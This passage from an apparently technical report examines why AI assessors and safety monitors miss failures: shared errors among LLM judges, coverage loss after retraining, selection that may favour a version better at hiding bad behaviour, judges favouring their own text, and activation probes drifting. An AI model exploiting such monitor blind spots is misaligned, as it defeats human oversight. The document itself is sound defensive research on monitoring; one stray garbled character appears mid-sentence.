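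Shared developers and architectures explain some of this agreement. Two models from the same developer agreed more often, by seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on Helm. A shared base architecture added about eight points on the larger leaderboard, where that information was available. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

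More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture. This is a problem for operators, who would want an accurate model as the assessor. But accuracy and similarity may be hard to separate in these data. An accurate model makes few errors, and a larger share of them may be unusually tempting wrong answers. The researchers acknowledge that the measure treats all wrong answers alike. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

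The researchers then used one model's answers to mark the others. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60 right, including 55 that the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on nine of these, the judge marks $55 + 9 = 64$ answers as correct, four too many. A stronger model with 90 right answers might score only about 80, because the judge marks as wrong every correct answer that differs from its own.

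The results followed this pattern. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The experiment used the judges' answers only as answer keys, and the judges did not read any model's reasoning. But an assessor that compares the subject system's answer with its own risks the same errors.

### Nine judges and about two votes

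Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that adding more judges helped very little. He gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered the same question for every pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. By that standard, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

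To express the overlap as a number of votes, he used a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{r}$ is the average error correlation over all pairs of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or 2.18, which means that the average of the nine judges' errors varies as much as the average of 2.18 independent judges' errors would. For five judges the result is 1.96. If the average correlation stayed at 0.391, adding more judges could not raise the result above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

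The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, an operator could not simply have used the best judge, because identifying it takes labelled data.

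Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items in total. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and different wrong answers on the other 22, where their disagreement would have been visible.

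Kohli tested several possible explanations for the correlation. Rewording the question or changing the order of the answers had almost no effect on it, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. Pairs of judges from the same model family had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for other pairs. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from competing companies.

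He also grouped the items by how much the human annotators had disagreed, and found that this accounted for only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% with finer groups. This rules out difficulty for people as the main cause, but Eckhardt and Lee's explanation could still hold. An item can be easy for people and hard for nearly every language model, and such items would produce this pattern.

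Many of the items are ambiguous, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. When Kohli kept only the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth just 2.67 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot responses, it was worth 1.99. He reports that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but he simulated those panels by drawing answers at random from the 100 collected for each item. People simulated this way cannot share a misconception that carries over from item to item, so the figure for people is probably too high.

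Judges that work differently can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models" with three ordinary language models on 5,003 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had also rated. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

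The Decider is itself a modified language model, so it is more like the other judges than its output suggests. Human raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, which would make every judge differ from the human ratings in the same direction. In either case, adding a second judge helped little. The researchers simulated a system that passed the Decider's uncertain cases to a language model, and even with the best possible thresholds, its accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points above that of the best single judge.

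### Pairing models from different families

Many designers choose an assessor from a different developer than the subject system, hoping that the two will make different errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both models accepted a false one. The claims came from five datasets, which covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical inference and film reviews.

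They obtained each model's verdict in two ways, from the probability it gave to the word "Yes" and from linear probes on its internal values. The comparison between families uses the probes. One kind of probe measures whether the internal values lie closer to the average for true claims or for false ones, and the other is a standard logistic classifier:

| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Different families | False agreement, same family | Different families |
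|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to averages | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic classifier | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing across families lowered the correlation with both probes but barely changed false agreement, which rose slightly with the logistic classifier. One reason is that two families had only one model each, so these models appeared only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with the logistic classifier was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs.

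In the joint-failure formula, about half of the false agreement came from the first term, $p_1p_2$, which depends only on the models' accuracy. The drop in correlation reduced false agreement by about one percentage point, while the rate for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Whether two models come from different companies is therefore a very weak predictor of how well one will check the other.

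Reading internal values instead of answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims when the researchers adjusted the models' answers to accept as many claims as the probes did. Nearly all of the improvement came from better accuracy. The accuracy term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes had an advantage because the researchers trained them on labelled claims but didn't train the models this way.

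### A test that needs no labels

All of these measurements require the right answers, which an operator usually doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that finds some shared errors without them. They give both models two claims of which exactly one is true, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one, even if the operator doesn't know which one it is.

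Here are the ways in which two models can share an error on one pair of claims, along with the case in which both are right:

| First model accepts | Second model accepts | Shared error? | Does the test count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | Yes | Yes |
| Both claims | Only the false one | Yes | No |
| Only the false one | Both claims | Yes | No |
| Only the false one | Only the false one | Yes | No |
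| Only the true one | Only the true one | No | No |

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. The test counts only those six, because in the other four the models do not both contradict themselves. An operator can therefore be sure that the models share an error on at least 6% of pairs, though the actual figure is 10%.

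The last two rows of the table are the main obstacle. In each, both models accept the same claim and reject the other, so someone who doesn't know which number is larger cannot tell a shared mistake from a correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels or further assumptions, the count of double acceptances is the best possible lower limit on shared errors. The only upper limit is the rate at which the models accept a common claim, which is usually too high to be useful.

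How much the test catches depends heavily on the models. Without correction, the models leaned towards answering "Yes", so they often accepted both a claim and its opposite, and the test caught 71% to 98% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. After the researchers corrected for this bias, it caught 30% to 78%. For the probes, it caught 5% to 77%. A model trained to answer opposite claims consistently would almost never accept both, so its count would be close to zero even if it shared many errors. A high count therefore proves there is a problem, but a low count is not evidence that the two systems are independent.

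On the three datasets of longer texts, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, after the correction for "Yes" answers. The test alone could establish only that 2% to 11% were false. The test also works only if the claims in each pair really are opposites. If a program generates the pairs and some contain two true claims, models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error.

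The test gives a total but doesn't show which of the remaining agreed claims are false. To find them, Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' internal values. Its AUC for ranking shared errors above correct agreements was up to 0.82 on familiar datasets but fell to about 0.65 on new ones. Using both models' internal values worked no better than using the better model's alone.

### Models that favour their own work

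When an assessor judges its own text, a preference for that text can add to the errors it shares with the subject system. A 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models can recognise their own text and tend to favour it.

A model's preference for its own output would matter in practice because even recent models fall short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. If an operator let a model like these decide whether its own reports needed human revision, a可preference for its own output could lead it to approve reports that a person would send back.

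A model can favour its own writing without recognising it. It produces the kind of answer that its training has led it to rate highly, so it will tend to rate that answer highly when judging it. A related model with similar training may do the same. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, judges inflated the scores of related models by choosing the same wrong answers, without seeing any text that could reveal the author.

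The effect may be small when answers are short and factual. In the multiple-choice tests by Xiao and colleagues, models judging their own answers did about as well as untrained outside judges. A model's preferences can influence its judgments much more on matters of taste, such as whether a report is thorough enough.

### Why the errors overlap

Shared training data is a likely cause. If a popular misconception appears on thousands of web pages, models from several companies will probably learn it. Developers also copy one another's methods, and some train new models on the output of older ones. The studies provide little direct evidence on these causes, because companies rarely publish their training data. In Kim and colleagues' data, developer, accuracy and the other recorded features explained only 34% to 61% of the variation in how often pairs of models agreed on errors.

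Some models favour the same answer, so they make some of the same errors. "Contradiction" was the correct answer for only 16.5% of Kohli's items, but half of the confusions on items that every judge got wrong came from wrongly choosing it. Similarly, if two models lean towards "Yes" and each accepts 60% of false claims, at least 20% of those claims must be accepted by both, however their errors are correlated.

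Testing can also increase the proportion of errors that are shared. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults in their programs occurred in two or more versions. One explanation they offered is that compilers and ordinary tests catch random, individual slips first, leaving misunderstandings that many programmers have in common. The same could happen with language models as developers remove the easy mistakes, which would fit the finding that more accurate models share more of their errors.

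An operator doesn't need to know why the assessor and the subject system make the same errors to measure how often they do, but the cause affects what might reduce the overlap. Using an assessor from a different developer may help if the errors come from shared training data, but dirt on a sign will hide the same details from every model that sees only the camera image.

### From fixed questions to a running system

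These studies mostly had two models answer the same question. An assessor at runtime usually does a different job, such as finding a flaw in an answer, rating how dangerous it is or comparing it with another sensor. The three runway checks in the previous section, which covered position, image quality and the network's internal values, overlapped about as much as independent checks would. Correlations between models that answer exam questions cannot be applied to checks like those.

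Errors could overlap more than in these experiments when one language model judges another's output. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when the claims come from the model under assessment instead of a fixed dataset, though they did not test this. A wrong answer from the subject system is one that at least one model was inclined to produce, and a fluent explanation can make another model more likely to accept it. Rao and Callison-Burch's study is closer to this situation because its judges rated complete texts without a reference answer, and those judges very often made the same errors.

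The error rates in the experiments are also much higher than an operator would accept in a car. This changes how much the correlation matters, as the formula shows for two equally accurate systems:

| Error rate of each system | Both wrong, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.26 | Correlation 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.37% |

At an error rate of 20%, close to that of Gorbett and colleagues' probes, a correlation of 0.36 makes joint failures about two and a half times as common as they would be if errors were independent. At 1%, the same correlation makes them 37 times as common and accounts for nearly all of them. If pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by the same amount at this error rate, it would prevent about a quarter of joint failures. So the finding that diversity barely helps may hold only for fairly inaccurate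 models. None of these studies measured the correlation at error rates as low as 1%.

The correlation measurements also weighted every error equally. A correlation of 0.3 may be tolerable if two models share mostly trivial mistakes, but even a low average correlation could hide a serious risk if both tend to miss dangerous drug doses. The average is even less relevant against an attacker who can try inputs on both systems, because the attacker will look for inputs that both accept, however rare they are among ordinary requests.

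An operator can measure how often the two systems' errors overlap on labelled cases from the actual application. If each system is wrong on 1% of cases, 1,000 cases should contain 0.1 joint failures on average when errors are independent, and about three when the correlation is 0.3. Finding two or more would be strong evidence of shared errors, since independent systems would produce that result about once in 200 such samples. Finding none would be less conclusive, because it would happen about 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.3 and about a third of the time with a correlation of 0.1. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make joint failures eleven times as common as independence predicts.

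## How an assessor loses accuracy when the subject system changes

An assessor's coverage is the fraction of the subject system's failures that the assessor catches, so it depends on which failures occur. Developers often retrain or replace the subject system without changing the assessor. Retraining can change which failures occur even if the input data hasn't drifted, so a coverage figure measured beforehand may no longer be valid.

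Suppose a sign reader gets 200 of 10,000 signs wrong, and the check rejects blurred images. It catches 90% of the reader's errors on blurred images and none of its errors on sharp ones. The developer then retrains the reader on blurred signs:

| | Errors on blurred images | Errors on sharp images | Caught | Missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 160 | 40 | 144 | 56 | 72% |
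| After retraining | 30 | 70 | 27 | 73 | 27% |

After retraining, the reader makes half as many errors, but the number that go undetected rises from 56 to 73. An engineer who assumed that coverage was still 72% would expect only 28. Undetected errors could not have increased if retraining had only removed errors. It also introduced new ones, because the reader got worse at sharp images while it got better at blurred ones.

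Even if an update halves the subject system's failures, undetected failures rise if the share that the check misses more than doubles. When coverage is very high, a small drop can cancel the whole benefit. A fall from 99% to 98%, for example, doubles the share missed. Retraining can change both the subject system's error rate and the error correlation in the joint-failure formula from the previous section. Guerin and colleagues define safety gain and residual hazard for the check and the subject system together, so engineers have to measure both quantities again after an update.

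A language model that checks another model's work can miss many more errors when the other model is stronger. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models share a developer, which may explain part of the gap, but nearly all the judges had more trouble with stronger models' errors. Stronger models tended to build a consistent solution on an early mistake, whereas weaker ones often contradicted themselves.

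If those percentages held for all problems, replacing the Llama model with Qwen3-32B would reduce the number of wrong solutions that get past the judge only if it cut the total number of wrong solutions by more than 61%. However, the study compared different models, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer retrains one.

### A simulated car at five stages of training

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested how retraining affects a shortcut for showing that a self-driving car is safe. Engineers estimate how often the car's controller creates a dangerous situation, separately estimate the share of those situations that the safety monitor fails to handle, and multiply the two. This takes much less testing than measuring the accident rate of the whole car. If that share stayed constant, engineers could also reuse their estimate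 of it after every update to the controller.

In the driving simulator CARLA, a neural network handled everything from perception to control of the car's motion. The researchers saved it at five successive stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor used no machine learning. It estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead with its own laser scanner and triggered emergency braking if the car came too close to stop safely.

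Each controller drove the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The researchers first recorded every trip without the monitor, stopping when the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the recordings with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. They set this limit because braking earlier on a false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard. Coverage was the share of recorded crashes that the braking prevented.

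C1 was the worst driver at every traffic level, C5 was the best and C2 was the second best. The comparison between C2 and C5 gave the most troubling result:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 | C5 | Coverage, C2 | C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
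| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

C5 alone was a safer driver than C2 alone at all four traffic levels, but the car with the monitor crashed more often under C5. Averaged over those levels, the monitored car's crash rate was 0.154 per kilometre under C2 and 0.174 under C5. Engineers who applied C2's coverage to C5 would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low.

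Terrosi and colleagues suggest that C5 had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, leaving the monitor with harder ones. They did not classify the crashes to confirm this. C5 also drove further before each crash, so it may have reached hazards that C2 never met.

More training did not always reduce coverage. Between C1 and C2, the controller's crash rate in default traffic nearly halved while coverage stayed at 76%. C3 drove worse than C2 and also had lower coverage. Over the whole of training, from C1 to C5, the monitored car's average crash rate still fell from 0.256 to 0.174 per kilometre.

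Even with C5 and the monitor, the simulated car crashed about once every eight kilometres in default traffic, far too often for a real road. The paper gives no margins of error, and with 600 trips per controller at each traffic level, the 4% rise in default traffic could easily be due to chance. The study tested only one sequence of controllers and one monitor. Under the replay method, the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them, whereas a real car that brakes hard after a false alarm may be hit from behind.

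The experiment therefore can't show how common such reversals are in real cars. Terrosi and colleagues present it as proof that reversals can happen, which is enough to invalidate a safety argument that assumes the monitor's coverage stays constant. Nobody appears to have published a replication, with a more mature driving system or otherwise. The safe course is to test the controller and the monitor together after each update, but this gives up most of the savings from skipping those tests.

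### Selecting a system by its assessor's scores

In the car experiment, the monitor played no part in training the controller. If developers do use an assessor's scores to choose or train the subject system, they may favour failures that the assessor misses. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a chatbot and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms. That version may rarely fail, or the assessor may classify its failures as harmless, and the developer can't tell which from the number of alarms.

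Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that choosing between saved versions in this way could accidentally favour one that is better at hiding bad behaviour. The paper predicts that this effect will be minor and that the safety benefits will outweigh it, but reports no measurements to support this.

Using several assessors only partly solves the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed what happens when a developer generates $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from $J$ judges. In a simple version of their model, each judge's error on an answer is the sum of an error $c$ that all the judges share and an error $u$ of its own. If these errors are independent and every judge's own errors vary equally, the average error has variance

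$$v = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Adding judges reduces the effect of their individual random errors but not of a bias they share. If all the judges overrate a confident tone, averaging their scores mostly cancels the random errors, so a confident wrong answer has a better chance of winning than it would with one judge.

Choosing the highest score makes this worse, because an answer is more likely to win if the judges have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab prove that the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, leaving aside any constant offset in the scores. If the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 0.5, the limits are:

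| Number of judges | $v$ | 2 candidates | 32 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.97 | 2.79 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.86 | 2.63 |

Even an unlimited number of judges with 1,000 candidates has the same limit as a single judge with 32. The limit grows slowly as candidates are added, which somewhat supports the view that choosing among a few saved versions does little harm.

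As with the true-or-false claims in the previous section, the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting it requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

The limit assumes that all judges score on a common, calibrated scale, that this calibration holds for the answers the developer searches through, and that large errors are no more common than a bell curve with variance $v$ would allow. The calibration may fail if the developer trains the subject system against the judges, because the system's answers then keep changing in response to the scores. The theorem does not cover that case, and the overstatement there could be larger.

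In a test with real judges, a very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Single judges did about three percentage points worse on average. No more elaborate way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The model solved so few problems that these results may not apply to stronger models.

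### Signals that change inside the model

A check that reads a model's activations can lose accuracy when the model changes, even if it is still looking for the same thing. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open-weight models to detect features of a request, such as harmful intent or personal information, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged.

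Rounding the models' weights to fewer bits lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. After fine-tuning, the AUC fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and ended up below 0.70 in about one in seven. Probes for personal information were affected most, perhaps partly because some of the fine-tuning changed how the models handled such information.

The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed. New probes trained on them typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. An engineer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a mapping from the new internal values back to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped values. In a smaller set of tests, this restored at least half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70 in all 111 cases that needed repair.

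The repair works because a request contains personal information regardless of what the model does with it. It would not have helped with C5's crashes if the failures themselves had changed. Assessors that read a model's written reasoning have a different problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

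### Assessors that keep learning

Engineers can also let an assessor keep learning after deployment. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tried this with robot arms whose control models act on camera images and written instructions. Their monitor is a small network that reads the control model's internal values and scores the risk of failure throughout a run. After each run, it receives a label for success or failure and refits only its last layer. Let $D_i$ be the monitor's average squared error over the $n_i$ steps of run $i$:

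$$D_i(w) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\left(w \cdot z_{i,t} - y_i\right)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, $z_{i,t}$ is the list of values that enter the last layer at step $t$, and $w$ is the list of that layer's weights. Apart from a small stabilising term, the new weights after run $m$ are those that minimise

$$a\,\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho^{\,m-i}\, D_i(w)$$

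Averaging over steps makes long and short runs count equally, and a $\rho$ slightly below 1 makes recent runs count a little more. The first term penalises distance from the original weights $w_0$, so the monitor changes little until enough outcomes have accumulated.

The monitor adjusts its alarm threshold only after successful runs, since an alarm can be false only if the run succeeds. To aim for a 10% false-alarm rate, it raises the threshold by 0.045 after a false alarm and lowers it by 0.005 after a success without an alarm. These changes cancel out when one in ten successful runs sets off an alarm. In one set of simulated tasks, the monitor flagged 94% of failures under this rule but 29% when it adjusted the threshold after every run, because correct alarms then raised the threshold too.

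The researchers then replayed 434 recorded runs by four control models on real arms. Partway through each sequence, the task or the version of the control model changed without warning. They compared the learning monitor with an identical one that stayed frozen, using an AUC that compares only runs of the same task:

| Runs scored | Frozen monitor | Learning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 0.62 | 0.56 |
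| First 10 after the switch | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 21st to 30th after the switch | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| All after the switch | 0.536 | 0.656 |

Before the switch, the frozen monitor already suited its task, and refitting it to a few more outcomes mainly added noise. After the switch, the learning monitor took about ten runs to outperform the frozen one. An operator who knows when a switch will happen could keep the monitor frozen until then. In a related test, the researchers reset the last layer to its original weights at the switch and let it learn from there. Its AUC was about 0.03 lower than with continuous learning, but still well above the frozen monitor's.

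In simulation, the researchers changed conditions such as lighting, camera position and wear on the arm. Learning raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.05 in four of five test suites and made no clear difference in the fifth. Before the conditions changed, learning lowered the AUC slightly in four of the five suites. Retraining the whole monitor on recent runs whenever a drift test raised an alarm did worse than leaving it frozen. Vaquet and Hinder similarly found that resetting a model after an alarm can do harm.

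Even after the switch, the learning monitor's AUC was 0.656, so it ranked a failed run above a successful one only about two times in three. It also needs a steady supply of correct labels. On the real-arm recordings, hiding half the outcomes lowered its AUC by 0.06, and reversing a fifth of them lowered it by about 0.04. Like other learned assessors, it would have little to learn from if failures were rare. If an alarm stops a live robot, the monitor never receives the label showing whether the alarm was right.

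## What makes a check independent, and what independence costs

An independent check is one whose failures do not have the same causes as the subject system's failures. Few checks are independent of every cause at once. Two sign readers from rival companies do not share software bugs, but mud on a sign can mislead both. Engineers can give a check different training data, a different model, another source of information or another method, or they can leave it to another organisation. Each difference removes some shared causes of failure and leaves others:

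| What differs | Shared cause it removes | Shared causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Wrong labels and gaps in one dataset | Misconceptions present in both datasets, details missing from the input |
| Model | Bugs and limits of one design | Common training text, details missing from the input |
| Source of information | A dirty lens, an outdated document | A wrong specification, conditions that affect both sources |
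| Method | Mistakes in patterns learned from data | A wrong specification, faulty input to both |
| Organisation | Pressure to release, one team's blind spots | Evidence that the developer selects, methods common to the whole field |

The first two rows differ because a trained model can go wrong in different ways. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, distinguishes three kinds of error. Approximation error arises when the chosen type of model cannot represent the true relationship. Estimation error arises because the training data is only a sample, and optimisation error because training stops short of the best settings for that data. Retraining the same design on the same data from another random start therefore changes only the optimisation error. New data changes the estimation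 error, and a new design changes the approximation error. For language models, a new design may not help much, since pairing models from different families barely reduced false agreement in experiments by Gorbett and colleagues.

Another source of information can help where a second model can't. A stored map of speed limits can contradict the sign reader even when every camera-based model misreads the sign. Mud doesn't affect the map, though it can miss temporary limits at roadworks. Engineers should still check where the map came from, because if its maker collected the limits by driving past the signs with a similar camera and reader, it may contain the same mistake.

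Moving the check to another organisation removes the developer's motive to overlook a problem before a release, but doesn't by itself remove the technical causes of shared errors. If an outside auditor judges a chatbot's answers with the model that the chatbot is built on, the auditor's check will still share the chatbot's errors.

### Rules that engineers can verify

A fixed rule or a physical limit usually catches far fewer errors than a learned check, but it can still remove more of the risk. Suppose a sign reader makes 1,000 errors on residential streets. In 970 of them the car drives a little too fast or too slowly, which does 1 unit of harm on average. In the other 30 the reader reports a motorway speed limit, which does 1,000 units. A rule that rejects any limit above 50 on a residential street catches only those 30 errors:

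| Check | Errors caught | Coverage | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: nothing above 50 | 30 | 3% | 97% |
| Learned check that catches 80% of each kind | 800 | 80% | 80% |

Engineers also know in advance that the rule will miss every misreading at or below 50. The 80% for the learned check is an average from tests, and nobody can list the inputs behind the other 20%. According to Delseny and colleagues, this difference arises because data determines what a learned component does, whereas instructions determine what classical software does. An engineer can review a rule line by line and test it on either side of its limit, but reading a neural network's code reveals very little about which signs it will misread.

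Verification covers the rule but not the information it receives. If satellite positioning places the car on the motorway beside the residential street, the rule will accept a motorway speed limit. But engineers can foresee this failure too, and estimate how often it will happen.

Simple rules can test whether complex work meets conditions that any acceptable answer must meet, although nobody can write a rule that decides whether a legal memo is sound or a diagnosis is right. For example, the cases cited in a memo must exist, a dose must not exceed the official maximum, and an agent that tidies one folder must not delete files in another.

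The subject system can sometimes provide evidence that is much easier to check than to produce. If it writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can verify every step, however hard the proof was to find. A person still has to confirm that the program has verified the intended theorem.

The objection still holds for everything else. A memo can cite real cases and be wrong about what all of them say, and only another model or a person could notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) therefore argues for using deterministic guardrails alongside model judges when agents improve themselves. Its experiments are narrow, since the agents and judges all came from one model family and each pass rate came from a single run. But the case for rules doesn't depend much on those experiments, because a rule can limit the worst outcomes while a less predictable judge assesses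 ordinary quality.

### How many cases people have to label

To find out how many failures an assessor misses, people can label a random sample of the cases it accepted. Suppose 1% of accepted cases are in fact failures. A sample of $n$ cases contains none of them with probability $0.99^n$, so a team that wants a 95% chance of finding at least one needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

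or 299 cases. If the team labels 299 cases and finds no failure, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

A system needs a true failure rate well below 1% to pass that test reliably. At a true rate of 0.5%, it would get through the sample with no failures only 22% of the time. The team can allow one failure if it labels 473 cases, or two if it labels 628, but even with 628 the same system would pass only about 39% of the time. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 labels.

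These numbers apply when missed failures make up 1% of accepted cases. An operator might instead want to know whether the assessor misses 1% of all failures (99% coverage), which would require 299 failures rather than 299 cases. If the subject system is wrong on 1% of its cases, people would have to label about 29,900 random cases to find that many failures.

Labelling the most suspicious cases finds more failures than labelling a random sample, but it doesn't measure the overall failure rate. Suppose there are 1,000 failures among 100,000 accepted cases, and a second check flags 2,000 cases that include 600 of the failures. Labelling a random 300 of the flagged cases would find about 90 failures, compared with about three in a random 300 of all accepted cases. But it would miss the 400 failures among the 98,000 unflagged cases, so people have to sample those too to estimate the overall rate.

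Human labels also contain errors. If reviewers catch every real failure but wrongly mark 1% of good outputs as failures, they will measure a true failure rate of 1% as about 2%. An audit of rare failures therefore needs careful labeling as well as enough labels.

### How far a judge can replace the labels

Because labels are expensive, developers often let a language model judge most of the cases and correct for its mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate, where many evaluations treat its verdicts as the truth. The simplest correction of this kind is

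$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Here $q$ is the share of outputs that the judge flags, $t$ is the share of failures it flags, $f$ is the share of good outputs it flags, and $p$ is the true failure rate. If the judge flags 5.75% of outputs, with $t = 0.80$ and $f = 0.05$, the failure rate is 1%. If $f$ is 0.055 instead, the failure rate is only about 0.3%. When failures are this rare, an error of half a percentage point in $f$ changes the estimate by a factor of three, and people have to label many good outputs to measure $f$ precisely.

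According to Kohli's summary, Dorner and colleagues (2025) proved that if a judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows where the half comes from. The method of Zhang and colleagues, described in the section on the condition of the model, combines a few human labels with many machine-made ones. If machine-made labels are plentiful and the weight $\eta$ is ideal, the number of human labels needed falls to a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the original number, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Suppose the subject system is wrong on a share $p$ of cases and the judge's verdicts are wrong equally often. The judge is most useful if it never misses a failure, so that all its mistakes are false alarms. It then flags a share $2p$ of cases,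 half of them real failures, and

$$\rho^2 = \frac{(p - 2p^2)^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-2p)} = \frac{1-2p}{2(1-p)} < \frac{1}{2}$$

With an error rate of 10%, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so a team that needed 1,000 human labels needs about 556. With an error rate of 1%, the team needs about 505. The saving shrinks quickly if the judge also misses failures. At an error rate of 10%, with the judge's mistakes split evenly between misses and false alarms, the team needs about 802.

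In this calculation, the only thing that matters about the judge is how often its verdicts are wrong, not its size. A small model that can look up the right dose may judge a large model's medical answers more accurately than the large model produces them, and could then reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. A team that wants to judge the most capable model available, with no extra information to give the judge, won't have a judge like this.

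### Who assesses the assessor

An assessor needs checking, and so does whatever checks it, but this is practical because not every level has to examine every case. A classifier has to score every conversation, for example, but people can test the classifier on a few hundred of them. The series of checks can end with a rule simple enough to verify, a sample that people have labelled, or an outcome such as whether a borrower repaid.

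Adding more models of the same kind does not make a check independent. Kohli tried established statistical methods for combining the votes of nine language-model judges. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges.

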